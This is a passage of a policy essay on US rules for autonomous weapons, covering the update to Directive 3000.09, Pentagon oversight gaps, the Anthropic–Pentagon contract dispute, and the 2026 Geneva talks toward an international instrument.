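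The memorandum also calls for rigorous testing, says commanders remain accountable, and criticises America's competitors for using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. But its main purpose is to speed up adoption and remove what it calls unnecessary barriers. The most important question about the update is whether those barriers include the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09.

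The deadline, 90 days from 5 June, was 3 September. As of early December, no new edition of the directive appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, so some of the new rules may never be public. The 2023 edition remains the best public guide to American policy, but it may already be out of date.

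There are two main proposals for what the update should say. Just Security proposes that the Pentagon keep its categories but define their limits more clearly, especially how closely bounded a "specific target group" has to be. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further, proposing that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike be treated as a weapon system in its own right.

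The CSIS proposal to apply the rules for autonomous weapons to targeting software has a clear advantage, because someone would have to test the software and officials would have to ask whether its users could exercise real judgement. An officer who approves a target every twenty seconds might not be able to. But a broad definition could erase the difference between software that recommends a target and a weapon that attacks one. The Pentagon could avoid this by applying the same testing requirements to both while keeping separate rules for weapons release.

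### Whether anyone checks

Rules about testing and monitoring depend on the people who carry them out. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment.

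This doesn't show that the Pentagon has broken Directive 3000.09. The principles come from a separate 2021 memo and are not binding, some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample out of more than 300. The staffing figures are more worrying. The Pentagon authorised the division that helps teach these principles to hire ten people in 2023, but by February 2026 the division had filled only three posts and was unlikely to fill the rest.

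The Pentagon is building a large organisation to acquire and use uncrewed weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October. The memo describes the mission as building cheap uncrewed capabilities quickly and at scale. Many of these will probably be ordinary remotely piloted drones, so the command's name is no evidence that it will release weapons without human involvement. But a force with thousands more drones will have a stronger incentive to have each operator make fewer decisions.

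Congress has mostly asked to be informed. The defence act for 2026 has a provision on notification of waivers under Directive 3000.09. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the act also adds terms about legal reviews when the Pentagon approves and deploys lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can still waive the rules, but notification makes it harder to do so quietly.

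The Senate Armed Services Committee has also proposed a command for robotic and autonomous systems in its defence bill for 2027. The command would have its own budget and the authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Its tests could be more realistic, because the people running them would know how units use the weapons. But an organisation created to field weapons quickly could also end up judging whether they are ready. Neither provision requires a person to decide on a target.

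### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In a contract dispute in February 2026, Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to promise not to use the company's technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Hegseth answered that Anthropic must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful.

Anthropic refused. It justified the limit on weapons by saying that current AI models are not reliable enough, but did not claim that a machine must never make such a decision. AP reports that Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude and that Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic then sued.

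The company's position doesn't fit either claim well. It went further than the narrow claim, because its refusal also covered planned attacks with fully autonomous weapons. But its objection, which was based on reliability, should disappear once tests show that the software is good enough, whereas Asaro's would remain. Anthropic in effect objected to autonomous release, not to helping with targeting. Claude was part of the Maven system during the war with Iran, where people approved the targets.

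If the legal argument against unplanned attacks is right, launching a drone without checking the area is unlawful, so the contract for lawful uses that the Pentagon demands would exclude it. But the law does not clearly require a person to choose each target, so the same contract would allow a planned attack in which the machine chose the targets. The Pentagon would also interpret the law itself, at least until a court disagreed.

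A government has good reasons not to let a supplier set these limits. Voters can remove a president but not the supplier's chief executive, and a commander shouldn't find out during a battle that a company disapproves of the mission. The June memorandum addresses this concern by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on.

However, a limit written into a contract is different from a switch that a company can turn off in the middle of a battle, because the buyer knows about the limit in advance and can plan around it or buy from someone else. Anthropic also knew more than most buyers could about where its model failed. If an engine maker said its engine was unsafe above a certain altitude, few air forces would treat the warning as an attempt to control defence policy.

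If competitors such as OpenAI, Google and xAI accept uses that Anthropic rejects, Anthropic's refusal changes who supplies the software more than what the military does with it. A competitor's contract might bar its models from autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. That restriction would add almost nothing to the existing rules, and it would loosen automatically if the Pentagon loosened its directive.

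The memorandum also makes refusal more costly by directing agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. The lawsuit is about how the government may treat a supplier that refuses, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not settle whether the Pentagon may use another company's model in an autonomous weapon.

### From Geneva in 2021 to Geneva in 2026

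A treaty could settle that question for the states that joined it, but governments have not yet started formal negotiations on one. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one member can block an agreement.

At the convention's review conference in December 2021, most members wanted to begin negotiating binding rules. A few military powers refused, and the conference agreed only to "consider proposals" over ten days of meetings in 2022. The United States had suggested a non-binding code of conduct, which won little support. Portugal proposed a compendium of how existing law applies, but others said the matter was too urgent for a review of existing law.

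The expert group kept working on a draft, and its June 2026 text has a fairly developed definition of the weapons. In the autumn, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Anews reports that the ICRC counts 163 states behind that call.

The support of 163 states is broad, but it is less useful for predicting what would happen in Geneva. The committee can act by majority vote, and its resolutions don't create binding law, so supporting one commits a government to little. At least 35 of the 163 states are not members of the convention, which has only 128 members. The roughly 100 states that supported binding rules in Geneva are probably a better measure of how many would negotiate seriously.

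The convention's next review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict the weapons. The conference's Swiss president told reporters that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Early on the morning of 21 November, the delegates settled on "elaborate" instead.

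Under the compromise, a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, with a binding protocol to the convention as one option. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that the delay puts civilians at risk.

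Governments have made progress, moving from considering proposals in 2021 to drafting an instrument in 2026. But they avoided the question that had divided them, and the new mandate still allows the same states to block a binding text in 2028. Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil complained that technology is moving faster than diplomacy. The first reports of the V2U, the Russian drone that may choose its own targets, came in 2025, and by 2028 armies may have several more generations of such weapons in service.

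The president said that the work would clarify which weapons international humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. This division could help negotiators deal with the difference between the narrow and wide claims. A treaty could put the narrow claim into law by prohibiting the use of an autonomous weapon where nobody has checked the area or set limits, and regulating its use where someone has. States that hold the wide claim would find this too weak, but states that already own weapons like the Harpy would have to change much less than under a treaty based on the wide claim.

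Some supporters of a treaty would rather negotiate it outside the convention. Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2021 that states had made the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions through independent processes. But the states with the most advanced weapons can refuse to join, as the United States, Russia and China did with the mine ban. A treaty without them could still affect what other armies buy and what manufacturers can sell, but it would not bind the Russian units launching drones at Kyiv.
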